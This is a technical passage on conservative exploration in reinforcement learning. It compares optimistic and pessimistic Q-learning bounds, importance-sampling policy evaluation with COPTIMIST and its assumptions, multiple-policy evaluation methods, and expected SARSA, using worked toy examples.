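To see why the table stays above Q*, write V*_h(s) for the largest Q*_h(s, a) in state s. After t visits, an entry is a weighted average of its past targets, with weights w_i that add up to 1. Subtracting the Bellman equation for Q* gives

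U_h(s, a) − Q*_h(s, a) = Σ_i w_i [U_{h+1}(s′_i) − V*_{h+1}(s′_i)] + Σ_i w_i [V*_{h+1}(s′_i) − E V*_{h+1}(s′)] + Σ_i w_i β_i

where s′_i is the next state at visit i, and U_{h+1} has the value it had at that visit. The proof works backwards from the end of the episode, as it did for CUCBVI. If U_{h+1} is already an upper bound on V*_{h+1}, the differences between them cannot be negative. The differences between V*_{h+1}(s′_i) and its expectation are sampling noise. A standard concentration inequality limits their weighted sum to c√(H³ℓ/t) with high probability, and the weighted bonuses add up to at least that much. So U_h(s, a) ≥ Q*_h(s, a), and the argument moves back one step.

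The noise in this proof involves only one function, V*, which does not depend on the data. Q-learning's bonus therefore avoids the factor of about √S that CUCBVI needs to evaluate an arbitrary policy.

The regret bound follows from the same decomposition. Since U_1(s_1) is at least J*, the regret of episode k is at most U_1(s_1) − J(π_k). An error at one step is multiplied by at most 1 + 1/H when it carries over to the previous step, which compounds to a factor of less than 2.72 over H steps. The rest of the bound is mainly the sum of the bonuses, which shrink like 1/√t. Their total therefore grows like the square root of the number of episodes, and the regret is of order √(H⁴SATℓ). A more complicated bonus, based on the observed variance of the next-state values, improves this to the √(H³SAT) given earlier. Both bounds limit the total loss over all the policies played, which can itself serve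 as a guarantee, but neither gives the value of a single policy before it runs.

### Adding a lower bound

Li, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Breaking the Sample Complexity Barrier to Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, run a second table alongside the first. Its entries L_h(s, a) start at zero, and the update subtracts the bonus:

L_h(s, a) ← (1 − η_t) L_h(s, a) + η_t [ r_h(s, a) + L_{h+1}(s′) − β_t ]

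Here L_h(s) is the highest value that the largest entry for state s has reached so far, so it never decreases. The proof for the upper table, with signs reversed, shows that L_h(s, a) ≤ Q*_h(s, a) with high probability.

Their algorithm, Q-EarlySettled-Advantage, uses the lower table to reduce noise in the upper one. Much of the noise in a Q-learning update comes from U_{h+1}(s′), which can vary between 0 and H depending on the next state. One remedy is to choose a reference function R that stays close to U, and to split the expected next value into two parts:

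E[U_{h+1}(s′)] = E[U_{h+1}(s′) − R_{h+1}(s′)] + E[R_{h+1}(s′)]

The difference U − R is small, so it adds little noise. Once R stops changing, the learner can estimate the expected value of R from all the data it collects from then on, not just the most recent visits. It is hard to know when to stop revising R, because a reference fixed too early is inaccurate, while frequent revisions waste the data already collected for the old one. Q-EarlySettled-Advantage fixes the reference for a state once U_h(s) − L_h(s) is at most 1. Because L_h(s) is no larger than V*_h(s), the learner then knows that U_h(s) is within 1 of the optimal value, without knowing V*_h(s) itself.

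The resulting regret is of order √(H²SAT) + H⁶SA, up to logarithmic factors, which is the best possible rate once T exceeds about SAH¹⁰. With ten states, two actions and five steps per episode, that is about 200 million steps. An earlier Q-learning algorithm that also used a reference function and a small memory needed about S⁶A⁴H²⁸ steps to reach this rate, or about 6 × 10²⁶ in the same example.

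Lower bounds on Q* serve a similar purpose when the state space is too large for a table. *VOQL* (Agarwal, Jin and Zhang, 2022) estimates Q* by regression and weights each observation according to the variance of its target. The target changes during learning, but the variance estimates for old observations must remain valid. The algorithm therefore derives them from two estimates of Q*, one deliberately high and one deliberately low. In a linear MDP with d features and a total reward of at most 1 per episode, its regret over N episodes is of order d√(HN) for large N, which matches the known lower bound on regret.

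In both algorithms, the lower bound helps measure how accurately the learner has estimated Q*. Neither algorithm uses it to decide whether a policy is good enough to run.

### The asymmetry between upper and lower bounds

No policy can do better than the optimal one, so Q^π ≤ Q* for every π, and any upper bound on Q* is also an upper bound on Q^π. But a lower bound L on Q* may not be a lower bound on Q^π, because Q^π could be below L while both are at most Q*.

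An invented example shows how far apart the two can be. Each episode starts in s_1 and has at most two steps. The action "safe" gives a reward of 0.8 and ends the episode. The action "go" gives no reward and leads to state u with probability p and to state w otherwise. In u, action a gives a reward of 1 and action b gives 0. In w, both actions give 1. The baseline policy takes "safe", so J_b = 0.8, and with α = 0.1 the floor is 0.72, as before.

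| | p = 0.1 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Q*_1(s_1, safe) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Q*_1(s_1, go) | 1 | 1 |
| Q*_2(u, a) | 1 | 1 |
| Q*_2(u, b) | 0 | 0 |
| Q*_2(w, a) and Q*_2(w, b) | 1 | 1 |
| Value of the policy "go, then b" | 0.9 | 0.1 |

An optimal player chooses a in u and earns 1 either way, so Q* is the same for every p. The policy "go, then b" earns 1 − p, which is well above the floor if p = 0.1 and far below it if p = 0.9. A learner whose upper and lower bounds both equalled Q* still could not tell these two cases apart. More data would not help if the learner used it only to tighten the bounds.

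Suppose the learner used the lower bound on Q*_1(s_1, go) in the conservative test anyway. With p = 0.9 and an accurate table, it would value "go, then b" at 1 per episode, when the true value is 0.1. Ten such episodes would add 2.8 to the recorded budget, while the real budget fell by 6.2.

The learner's only other source of information about p is its visit counters. Only "go" leads to u and w, so the counts at the second step show how often it led to each. This no longer works if we add a third action, "detour", which also gives no reward and leads to u with probability q and otherwise to w. If the learner has taken "go" and "detour" equally often, the counters show only how often the two together led to u. The case p = 0.1, q = 0.9 then produces the same counts on average as the case p = 0.9, q = 0.1, and Q* is again identical in both. The value of "go, then b" is still 0.9 in one case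 and 0.1 in the other.

### Why an optimistic learner would choose b

The learner doesn't know at first that b is a bad choice in u, so it has to find out by trying it. The entry for b starts at H = 2. As the learner gains experience with a, the bonus shrinks and the entry for a falls towards 1. Once the entry for a drops below 2, the learner picks b. It may choose b again even after receiving a reward of 0, because the new entry for b includes a large bonus. With p = 0.9, c = 1, δ = 0.05 and a plan of 1,000 episodes, the learner would choose b several dozen times.

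These trials are wasteful here, but a learner needs them, as the combination lock showed. *Optimistic Exploration Even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (Rashid, Peng and colleagues, 2020) gives a simpler case, a single state with two actions that pay 0.1 and 1. If both estimates start at zero, a learner that always takes the action with the higher estimate never tries more than one of them, and in half of all runs it takes the 0.1 action forever. The paper's algorithm also starts its estimates at zero, but adds a separate bonus that is large for untried actions. The paper shows that without this bonus in the choice of actions, regret can grow linearly.

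Model-based evaluation would handle the same situation better because it can distinguish two cases that look the same in Q-learning's table. If "go" had led to u on 10 percent of a large number of visits, CUCBVI could allow for the worst possible payoff from b and still give the policy a value close to 0.9, so it would let the learner try b at little risk. If "go" had led to u on 90 percent of visits, the pessimistic value would be close to 0.1, and the learner would have to build up a budget first.

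### What Q* does reveal about other policies

A comparison of the two Bellman equations shows which information is missing. The rewards cancel, and the difference between the optimal value and the value of π in state s is

V*_h(s) − V^π_h(s) = [V*_h(s) − Q*_h(s, π(s))] + E[V*_{h+1}(s′) − V^π_{h+1}(s′)]

The first bracket is the loss from taking π's action once and then acting optimally. Applying the equation repeatedly until the end of the episode gives

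J* − J(π) = Σ_h E_π[ V*_h(s_h) − Q*_h(s_h, π(s_h)) ]

So the value of π depends on how much each of its actions loses and how often π reaches the states where it takes them. Q* gives the losses. In the example, b loses 1 in u and nothing in w. The frequencies depend on the transition probabilities, which Q* does not contain.

Without the frequencies, the learner can still assume the worst. It can replace the expected loss at each step with the largest loss that π incurs in any state at that step. With upper and lower tables in place of Q*, this gives a valid pessimistic estimate for any policy:

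J(π) ≥ L_1(s_1) − Σ_h max over s of [U_h(s) − L_h(s, π(s))]

For "go, then b" the result is at most zero whatever p is, because in the worst case "go" always leads to u. The estimate is useful only for policies close to optimal in every state, and only when the learner has good data on every state. In a state the learner has never visited, U is H and L is 0, so one such state makes the bound worthless, even if π would never go there.

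Li, Shi and colleagues do show that, in the long run, the two tables nearly agree on most of the learner's visits. Up to a constant, U_h(s, a) and L_h(s, a) differ by more than ε on at most H⁶SAℓ/ε² visits, and this bound grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes. However, it counts visits over the whole of learning. A per-episode test would need a guarantee that the next episode will avoid the states where the tables still differ, which this result does not provide.

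### How much a learner must store to evaluate every policy

The same difficulty arises with any number of states. Suppose that in every state, action a gives reward 1 and action b gives reward 0, regardless of the next state. The optimal policy always chooses a, so Q*_h(s, a) = H − h + 1 and Q*_h(s, b) = H − h. These values are the same for all transition probabilities, so even an exact table of Q* would contain no information about the transitions.

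The values of other policies do contain this information. Let π be a policy that always chooses a, and let π′ be identical except that it chooses b in one state s′ at step h + 1. For any state s and action x at step h,

Q^π_h(s, x) − Q^π′_h(s, x) = P_h(s′ | s, x)

because switching to b costs exactly 1, and only if the learner reaches s′. In general, the difference equals the transition probability multiplied by the difference in worth between the two actions available in s′. Anyone who can look up the values of all policies can therefore work out the probability of reaching every next state that offers choices of different worth. For each state, action and step there are S − 1 such probabilities to recover, which makes on the order of S²AH numbers, against the SAH in Q-learning's table.

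Rounding the values does not change this conclusion. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to each state in one half of the states, and the learner has to store which half. Consider two candidate halves that share at most three quarters of their members, and let B be the states in the first that are not in the second. A policy that chooses b in B loses at least 0.25 if the first half is the true one, and nothing if the second is. Estimates accurate to within 0.1 can distinguish the two cases. The number of halves that differ this much from one another grows exponentially with S, so storing the right one takes a number of bits proportional to S. If each combination of state, action and step has its own unknown half, the total is proportional to S²AH, so a table with SAH entries of ordinary precision is too small once S is large.

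Some variants of Q-learning do use that much memory. Li, Shi and colleagues describe one, UCB-M-Q, that keeps extra values to correct its estimates and must store on the order of S²AH numbers. It is therefore not model-free by Jin and colleagues' definition, although it never estimates a transition probability.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call a model value equivalent to the environment if its Bellman updates are correct for chosen sets of policies and functions. As these sets grow, fewer models qualify, until only the true one is left. In their follow-up, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), a model only has to give the chosen policies their correct values, and several different models can qualify even when the set contains every policy. If w in the example were really two states in which both actions give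 a reward of 1, no policy's value would depend on how often "go" led to each one. A conservative learner could not infer that frequency from the values, and would not need it.

The memory argument concerns tight estimates for all policies in an unstructured MDP, and a learner may need less than this. Loose estimates take little memory, since zero is always a valid lower bound. The rewards are fixed, so the learner can also ignore differences between states that do not affect the rewards. If it considers only a few policies, it can keep a table of Q^π for each one, with SAH entries per table. Structure in the environment can also reduce the memory needed. In a deterministic MDP, each action leads to one known next state, so a complete model has SAH entries, the same as Q-learning's table. In a linear mixture MDP, the model consists of d weights if the transitions are the same at every step.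 The argument still rules out a general method that reads any policy's value from a table of Q-learning's size.

### The policy that pessimistic Q-learning certifies

The lower table is more useful in offline reinforcement learning, where the task is to find a good policy using only a fixed dataset. The data come from a behaviour policy μ, such as a company's existing procedure. In *Pessimistic Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2022) apply the update for L to such a dataset, with a slightly larger penalty, and use each episode once. Their algorithm, LCB-Q, also stores a policy π̂. Whenever L_h(s) increases, the algorithm sets π̂_h(s) to the action with the largest entry in the lower table for that state and step.

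LCB-Q's lower value is a lower bound on the value of π̂ itself, and not merely on the optimal value. This follows from the update rule by another induction from the end of the episode. Suppose that L_{h+1} is at most V^π̂_{h+1} in every state. If L_h(s) is still zero, it is a valid lower bound because rewards are never negative. Otherwise, it equals the entry for π̂'s action at the time of the last increase, which is a weighted average of the targets r_h + L_{h+1}(s′_i) − β_i. The algorithm had computed each L_{h+1} before it read the next state s′_i, so any difference between L_{h+1}(s′_i) and its expectation is sampling noise, and the penalties outweigh it. The older versions of L_{h+1} in the average are no higher than the current one, because L never falls. The current one is at most V^π̂_{h+1}. Putting these together,

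L_h(s) ≤ r_h(s, π̂(s)) + E[V^π̂_{h+1}(s′)] = V^π̂_h(s)

At the first step, this gives L_1(s_1) ≤ J(π̂). The conservative test requires this kind of estimate, and the algorithm obtains it without a model.

How good π̂ is depends on the data. Shi and colleagues measure their quality by a coefficient C*, the largest ratio between how often the optimal policy takes an action in a given state and step and how often μ does. Suppose that a company's procedure in the two-step example takes "go" in one episode out of ten, and otherwise agrees with the optimal policy. Then C* is 10. The dataset does not have to cover actions that the optimal policy never takes. Over T steps of data, Shi and colleagues prove that

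J* − J(π̂) ≤ c′ √(H⁶SC*ℓ³/T)

for some constant c′, with high probability. This matches the known bound for a comparable model-based method, up to logarithmic factors. A refined version with a reference function reduces H⁶ to H⁴ for large T, which is the best possible. If the company has only ever played "safe", C* is infinite and the theorem does not apply. The lower value for "go" stays at zero, and once there are enough data for the lower value of "safe" to be positive, π̂ plays "safe" too.

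The proof that L_1(s_1) ≤ J(π̂) still holds when the learner chooses its own actions instead of following a fixed behaviour policy, because the noise in the next state does not depend on how the learner chose the action. Li, Shi and colleagues prove only that the lower table is below Q* and V*, but a learner that runs their algorithm could also store π̂, using SH additional entries, and so have a certified policy at all times. When L_1(s_1) reaches the floor of 0.72, the learner could play π̂ without violating even the per-episode constraint. By the same reasoning, L_1(s_1, x) is a pessimistic estimate of the value of taking action x at the start and following π̂ afterwards.

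This certificate does not extend to the optimistic policy, which takes the action with the largest upper bound in each state. In the example, suppose the learner has plenty of data on a in u and little on b. Then L_2(u, a) is close to 1 and π̂ chooses a, while the optimistic policy chooses b because its bonus is still large. The lower value of "go" is an average of past values of L_2(u) and L_2(w), and L_2(u) is the lower value of choosing a. To evaluate "go, then b", the learner would have to replace L_2(u) with L_2(u, b) for the share of visits on which "go" led to u. This share is an estimate of p, which the table doesn't store. The two policies agree in states where the same action has the largest upper bound and the largest lower bound, and they differ where the learner explores.

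Playing only certified policies would avoid the problem, but the learner would learn nothing about other actions. If it begins with "safe", it gradually raises that action's lower value towards 0.8 but gains no data on "go", whose lower value remains zero. The certified policy is then always "safe". To do better, the learner has to take "go" before its table can certify the result.

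## Estimating an untried policy by reweighting past trajectories

In the previous section's example, Q-learning's table does not record how often "go" led to state u, but a learner that keeps complete records of its episodes can work out the value of "go, then b" without estimating that frequency. It can use importance sampling, which estimates an average under one probability distribution from samples drawn from another.

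### Why the transition probabilities cancel

The states and actions of one episode form a trajectory τ, with total reward R(τ). Its probability under a policy π is a product of the policy's choices and the environment's responses:

q(τ | π) = π_1(a_1 | s_1) × P_1(s_2 | s_1, a_1) × π_2(a_2 | s_2) × P_2(s_3 | s_2, a_2) × … × π_H(a_H | s_H)

Suppose that a different policy μ collected the data. The importance weight of a trajectory is its probability under π divided by its probability under μ. The environment's factors are the same in both, so they cancel:

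w(τ) = q(τ | π) / q(τ | μ) = [π_1(a_1 | s_1) / μ_1(a_1 | s_1)] × … × [π_H(a_H | s_H) / μ_H(a_H | s_H)]

The learner has access to both policies, so it can calculate w(τ) for every recorded episode. It estimates J(π) by averaging w(τ)R(τ) over these episodes. The estimate is correct on average because weighting each trajectory by q(τ | π)/q(τ | μ) turns an average under μ into an average under π.

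In the two-step example, let μ choose each action with probability 1/2. Episodes with "go" and then b have weight 2 × 2 = 4, and all others have weight 0. Out of 1,000 episodes, about 250 have weight 4. If p = 0.9, about 25 of those pass through w and earn 1, so the estimate is 4 × 25 / 1,000 = 0.1. If p = 0.1, about 225 of them earn 1, so the estimate is 0.9. Both estimates match the true values, and the calculation never uses p. The records also show whether an episode began with "go" or "detour", which the visit counters did not.

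The method needs data from a policy that sometimes takes the actions π would take. If the baseline always takes "safe", its records contain no episode that begins with "go", so every weight for "go, then b" is 0. The estimate is then also zero, which is still pessimistic because rewards are never negative, but the learner learns nothing from it.

### The cost of long episodes

Suppose there are two actions per step, π is deterministic, and μ picks uniformly at random. The weight is 2^H if μ takes π's action at every step, which has probability 2^(−H), and 0 otherwise. The average weight is therefore 1, but the weight's second moment (the average squared weight) is 2^(−H) × (2^H)² = 2^H, which is 1,024 at H = 10.

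Suppose that π always earns exactly 1. The variance of a single weighted return is then 1,023, so the learner needs about 102,000 recorded episodes to reduce the standard error to 0.1. If the learner could run π instead, 25 episodes would be enough, as they would be for any policy whose return lies between 0 and 1.

The growth is slower when the two policies are similar, but it is still exponential in H:

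| Probability that μ takes π's action, at each step | Second moment at H = 10 | Second moment at H = 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,024 | 2 × 10^90 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 5 × 10^13 |
| 0.99 | 1.1 | 20 |

### Pooling data from many policies

An exploring learner has another difficulty, which is that its data come from many policies, often with only an episode or two from each. Papini, Metelli and colleagues (2019), in *Optimistic Policy Optimization via Multiple Importance Sampling*, pool these episodes and compare π with the average of all the policies played so far:

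w(τ) = (k − 1) q(τ | π) / [q(τ | π_1) + … + q(τ | π_{k−1})]

The transition probabilities still cancel because the same factors appear in every term. This choice of weights, called the balance heuristic, also limits the size of each weight. If the learner has played π in N of the k − 1 episodes, no weight can exceed (k − 1)/N.

Write D(π) for the second moment of the pooled weights, and D(π‖π_j) for the second moment that the data from π_j alone would give. Both are exponentiated Rényi divergences, a measure of how much two distributions differ. They equal 1 when the distributions are identical. Papini and colleagues prove that D(π) is at most the harmonic mean of the separate divergences, which means that

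(k − 1)/D(π) ≥ 1/D(π‖π_1) + … + 1/D(π‖π_{k−1})

The right side works as an effective number of episodes. A past episode played with π counts as one, and an episode from the random policy above counts as 1/1,024.

A few very large weights can still distort the average, so the estimator caps each weight at a threshold that rises with the amount of data. If returns are never negative, capping can only lower the expected estimate, and in exchange the estimate stays close to its mean with high probability. With R_max for the largest possible return, the estimate Ĵ_k(π) satisfies

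|Ĵ_k(π) − J(π)| ≤ β_k(π) = R_max (√2 + 4/3) √(D(π) ln(1/δ) / (k − 1))

with probability at least 1 − δ on each side. For returns of at most 1 and δ = 0.05, a margin of 0.2 takes an effective sample of about 565 episodes. The learner would need 579,000 episodes from the random policy to reach it at H = 10.

Sharing data still helps when the policies are similar. On a control task with 100 candidate policies, the OPTIMIST algorithm of Papini and colleagues, which uses this estimator, had much lower regret than a standard bandit algorithm that evaluated each candidate using only that candidate's episodes. A Gaussian-process method did better than both.

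### COPTIMIST

OPTIMIST plays the policy in its class with the highest optimistic estimate, Ĵ_k(π) + β_k(π). COPTIMIST, introduced by Daoudi and colleagues, adds CUCBVI's conservative test, with Ĵ_k(π) − β_k(π) as the pessimistic estimate. If the chosen policy fails the test, the learner runs the baseline for that episode. Either way, it adds the new trajectory to its archive, which it can also use to estimate J_b if J_b is unknown.

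The earlier *Conservative Optimistic Policy Optimization via Multiple Importance Sampling* also describes a less wasteful version. The learner finds every policy that would pass the test and plays the most optimistic of them, instead of testing only the most optimistic policy overall. It can therefore try a modest improvement on the baseline when the most optimistic policy overall is too risky.

An older line of work provides a performance guarantee without deliberate exploration. *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, presents a batch algorithm for which the user sets a lowest acceptable performance. The algorithm returns a policy below that level with probability at most δ.

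### The theorem and its assumptions

Daoudi and colleagues prove that COPTIMIST satisfies the cumulative constraint in every episode with probability at least 1 − δ. With Δ = J* − J_b, their Theorem 3.1 also bounds the regret. In its most common form,

Regret(K) ≤ c Regret_O(K) + c Δ/(αJ_b) × [ 2(D_max ℓ)² / (Δ + αJ_b) + H + 1.65 G W ]

Here Regret_O(K) is OPTIMIST's regret over the exploratory episodes. It is of order √K for a finite class of policies and √(dK) for a class with d continuous parameters. The second term is the regret from the baseline episodes. In that term, ℓ grows like log K and c is an unspecified constant. The other symbols come from the theorem's three assumptions.

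The baseline must be suboptimal, so Δ > 0. This excludes only the case where the learner has nothing to gain. With an optimal baseline and a small α, no new policy would ever pass the test.

The most restrictive assumption is that the divergence D(π) stays below some finite D_max, whichever policies in the class the learner has played and whichever it considers next. This excludes any class with two deterministic policies that act differently in a state they both reach, because one of them has probability zero of producing some of the other's trajectories. Ordinary decision rules such as "always take safe" are therefore excluded. If every policy gives each action a probability of at least 0.1, D_max is finite but can be as large as 10^H. The best policy in such a class still takes bad actions some of the time, and J* in this theorem is the value of that policy, not of the best policy overall.

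Lastly, for a continuous policy class, the parameters must lie in a box of half-width W, and a small change in them may change the value by at most G times the size of the change. This excludes policies with sharp thresholds, such as "order when stock falls below x", because a tiny change in x can change the decision.

The bound does not depend on the number of states, so the theorem covers continuous states, which CUCBVI cannot handle. The proof follows the same argument as CUCBVI's, but its steps lead to D_max ℓ rather than the square in the published statement. Even so, the bound is of little use for short runs. With the running example's values, 100 candidate policies, D_max = 10 and δ = 0.05, the bound on the number of baseline episodes exceeds K until K reaches about 470,000.

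The proof also doesn't fully match the algorithm, because the inequality behind β_k assumes independent trajectories from policies fixed in advance, while COPTIMIST picks its policies in response to earlier trajectories. This can bias the balance heuristic, because the weight of an old trajectory depends on the policies that the learner chose after seeing it. Suppose that policy A picks one of two actions at random and policy B always picks the first. The first action gives a reward of 1 and the second gives 0. The learner plays A once, then plays A again if it picked the first action and B otherwise. Before any capping, the expected estimate of A's value is 0.54, while the true value is 0.5. The error is small, but it is unsafe because it makes A look better than it is.

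For a continuous class, the proof also applies the inequality to π_k as if the learner had not used the data to choose it. For a finite class, the proof avoids this second problem by dividing δ among all the policies. Both gaps can probably be fixed, though with wider margins. For example, plain importance weights divide only by the trajectory's probability under the policy that produced it, so later choices do not affect them.

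Adaptive data collection can harm estimation more when policies do not overlap. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Adaptively Collected Data* (2023) constructs two environments where, with probability 1/2, a chance event in the first trajectory leads to data that look the same in both, so no estimator can be accurate in both with high confidence. COPTIMIST's assumption of bounded divergence excludes such cases.

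### Randomising the parameters instead of the actions

Papini and colleagues use a different policy class in all their experiments. At the start of each episode, the learner draws the policy's parameters θ from a distribution ν_ξ, called a hyperpolicy, and then follows the deterministic policy π_θ for the whole episode. The learner learns ξ, for example the mean of a Gaussian.

Once the learner has drawn θ, the rest of the episode has the same probability whichever hyperpolicy θ came from. The action probabilities now cancel along with the transition probabilities, and what remains is

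w = (k − 1) ν_ξ(θ) / [ν_{ξ_1}(θ) + … + ν_{ξ_{k−1}}(θ)]

The weights involve no product over steps, so they do not grow with H. The divergence between two Gaussians also has a closed form, which is exp((ξ − ξ_j)²/σ²) when both have standard deviation σ. An old episode therefore counts as 0.37 of a new one if the means are one σ apart, 0.018 at two σ and about 0.0001 at three. With randomised actions, Papini and colleagues call the divergence between trajectory distributions intractable. A learner could estimate this divergence from samples, but would then lose the regret guarantee, and the known estimators tend to be unstable.

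Gaussian hyperpolicies also satisfy the condition on small changes, because averaging over θ smooths out sharp thresholds. However, the constraint now applies to the average value over θ drawn from ν_ξ, and the policy π_θ that the learner runs in an episode can be much worse than this average.

The difficulty now comes from the number of parameters instead of the length of the episode. In d dimensions, the exponents for each parameter add up. Finding the most optimistic hyperpolicy is also hard because the objective has many local maxima. The practical version of the algorithm searches a grid that becomes finer over time. Papini and colleagues show that keeping regret of order √K takes time exponential in d. If the time per episode may grow only quadratically with the number of past episodes, the regret bound is of order d K^(1−1/d). For a small neural network with 1,000 parameters, the bound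 grows as K^0.999, which is almost linear.

### The experiments

Daoudi and colleagues first compared COPTIMIST with CUCBVI on a three-by-four grid with a goal worth 0.5 and a trap worth −1. Episodes had H = 10 steps, and the constraint allowed the learner to lose up to a fraction α = 0.1 of the baseline's value. Neither algorithm violated the constraint, and CUCBVI had lower regret.

The comparison favored COPTIMIST. Every policy in its class followed an optimal policy π* with some probability and otherwise acted at random, so COPTIMIST only had to learn that a higher probability was better, whereas CUCBVI had to learn the route itself. Regret was also measured against the best policy that COPTIMIST could represent. The trap's negative reward violates the assumption that returns are non-negative. This matters for safety because capping the weight of an episode with a negative return raises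 the estimate. Adding 1 to every return before weighting and subtracting it afterwards would solve this. The hyperpolicies had means from −5 to 5 and σ = 1, so D_max was finite, as the theorem requires, but as large as e^100.

The second test was continuous MountainCar, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. Reaching the top earns a reward of 100, minus a penalty for the force used. Position and velocity are continuous, so CUCBVI does not apply directly. Episodes had H = 300 steps, but the hyperpolicy had only two learnable parameters. The baseline was a half-trained policy with a value of 17, so with α = 0.5 the floor was 8.5. COPTIMIST never violated the constraint and ended with nearly the same performance as OPTIMIST, which learned faster but violated the constraint for part of the run.

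These results depend on a change to the algorithm. Daoudi and colleagues clipped the margin β_k at 20 because the theoretical margin made the learner too cautious. In an earlier attempt they clipped it at 100, and after 5,000 episodes the margins were still close to that limit. A candidate with an estimated value of 17 then had a pessimistic value of −83, so the learner had to play the baseline for about 11 episodes before it could play the candidate for one. It found good policies but rarely played them. With a margin of 20, the same candidate requires fewer than two baseline episodes.

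Clipping the margin at 20 removes the formal guarantee from the reported run. Even if every past episode had used the candidate policy, the formula would give a margin of about 105 after 100 episodes and 19 after 5,000, so the clipped margin is narrower than the guarantee requires for almost the whole experiment. If the true margin was about 100 after 5,000 episodes and shrank like 1/√k, the learner would have needed about 125,000 episodes to reach 20 without clipping. The absence of violations suggests that the theoretical margins are much too wide for this task, but this evidence comes from five runs of one problem with a loose floor and does not extend the theorem to the clipped algorithm.

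*Conservative Optimistic Policy Optimization via Multiple Importance Sampling* reports a third experiment, on the stockroom problem with α = 0.1 and 10,000 steps. The code allowed only linear policies, which fit this problem poorly because its best policy is a threshold rule. OPTIMIST's regret grew linearly and was worse than the baseline's. The conservative version's test protected it from poor candidate policies, so it stayed close to the baseline, but it found no policy that improved on it. In the same experiment, the model-based CUCRL2 did learn, only a little more slowly than its unconstrained counterpart.

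### What this means for Q-learning

COPTIMIST shows that a learner can check the cumulative constraint without estimating transition probabilities. It is model-free only in the looser sense, because it keeps an archive. With hyperpolicies the archive is small, since the learner stores only the parameters it drew, the hyperpolicy it drew them from and the return. In MountainCar, that is five numbers per episode.

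COPTIMIST is also a different kind of algorithm from Q-learning. It treats each policy as an arm of a bandit and learns only from total returns, with no Bellman equation or value table. It must find a policy that is better as a whole and can't improve one action in one state, as Q-learning can.

A Q-learner could also keep an archive and use it to test policies derived from its table. Suppose it has played "go" followed by a in u and b in w, and must now evaluate "go, then b". Past episodes through w match the candidate and get weight 1, while those through u get weight 0. The average is 1 − p, a valid pessimistic estimate that uses information missing from the table, even though the learner has never tried b in u.

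Reweighting works over two steps but not over many. Optimistic Q-learning plays deterministic policies, so an episode gets zero weight if the learner took even one action that the candidate policy would not have taken. COPTIMIST's theorem does not cover this case because the divergence can be infinite. Randomising the actions would make it finite, but the weights would then grow exponentially with H. Daoudi and colleagues switch to a different estimator when they apply the conservative test to deep Q-learning.

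### Evaluating many policies at once

Reweighting is inefficient partly because it uses whatever data the learner already has. Other researchers choose which data to collect for the estimate. In *Multiple-policy High-confidence Policy Evaluation*, Dann, Ghavamzadeh and Marinov (2023) ask how many episodes it takes to estimate the values of M policies to within ε. Running each policy separately takes about 2H²M ln(2M/δ)/ε² episodes. For 100 policies and five steps per episode (H = 5), with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 4.1 million.

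Dann and colleagues reduce this by building the trajectories of all M policies together. Whenever several policies are in the same state and choose the same action, they share one sample of the next state. Each policy still receives a trajectory with the correct distribution, without importance weights. The number of samples needed depends on the expected disagreement, which is the average number of different state-action pairs in the M trajectories. This is never more than MH, and is much smaller when the policies mostly agree.

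In one example, all but one of M policies take the same first action. Either first action leads to a rewarding or an unrewarding state with nearly equal probability. An algorithm that samples the policies equally often gets only 1/M of its data from the policy that differs, so it needs on the order of M/ε² episodes. Sharing samples across policies reduces this to log(M)/ε², plus a term that grows more slowly as ε shrinks.

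The method must be able to sample the next state from any state and action it chooses, which a simulator allows. Without a simulator, the learner must first find which of the M policies reaches each state most often, then run that policy until it reaches that state. This preliminary phase takes up to about SH²M/ε episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. States that no policy reaches often take many episodes to sample.

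*Multiple-policy Evaluation via Density Estimation* (Chen, Pacchiano and Paschalidis, 2024) avoids some of this sampling with an algorithm called CAESAR. CAESAR first uses on the order of 1/ε samples to estimate roughly how often each policy visits each state. It then uses these estimates to calculate a nearly optimal mixture of the policies for collecting data. The paper describes a case in which M policies differ only in their first action, all first actions have the same effect, and the only reward comes from a rarely visited state. In this case, the bound of Dann and colleagues grows with M, while CAESAR's does not.

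*Adaptive Exploration for Multi-Reward Multi-Policy Evaluation* (2025) extends the problem to several reward functions and finds that the amount of data needed depends on the hardest policy-reward pair, not on the sum over all pairs. For linear bandits, *Explore Once, Evaluate Many* (2026) shares observations across contexts and actions, but must still query every target policy in every context.

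These savings do not make data collection safe. Dann and colleagues set no floor on returns during collection, and their algorithm runs every target policy in the preliminary phase, before it has estimated the value of any. In the running example, a conservative learner would have to play nine baseline episodes for each of those runs that earned nothing. CAESAR chooses its mixture for accuracy, so it may give a large share to a poor policy that visits states important for evaluating many others. A floor on the mixture's expected return would prevent this, but the learner could check that floor only if it had lower bounds on the same policy values it is collecting data to estimate.

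## Estimating an untried policy by fitting its own Q-function

Reweighting requires whole episodes whose actions match the candidate policy's, and these become too rare when episodes have many steps. The Bellman equation for Q^π relates the value of an action to the values one step later, so a learner can evaluate the policy from single transitions instead. These transitions can come from episodes that are otherwise very different from those the policy would produce.

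### Replacing the maximum

Q-learning's target contains the largest entry for the next state, because an optimal player would choose the best action there. To estimate Q^π for a fixed policy π, the learner replaces this maximum with the value of whatever π would do. Writing q_h(s, a) for the entries of the new table, the update is

q_h(s, a) ← (1 − η_t) q_h(s, a) + η_t [ r_h(s, a) + Σ_a′ π_{h+1}(a′ | s′) q_{h+1}(s′, a′) ]

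This method is called expected SARSA. It averages over the next actions π could choose, weighted by their probability under π, so any policy can collect the data. The older SARSA method (state, action, reward, state, action) uses the next action the learner took, so it estimates the value of the policy that collects the data.

In the two-step example, let π be "go, then b". The entry for b approaches 0 in u and 1 in w. The target for "go" is then close to 0 after a move to u and close to 1 after a move to w, so the entry for "go" approaches 1 − p, the policy's true value. In Q-learning's table, the same entry approaches 1 for every p. The new table has a separate entry for "detour", which approaches 1 − q, so it distinguishes the two cases that gave identical visit counts.

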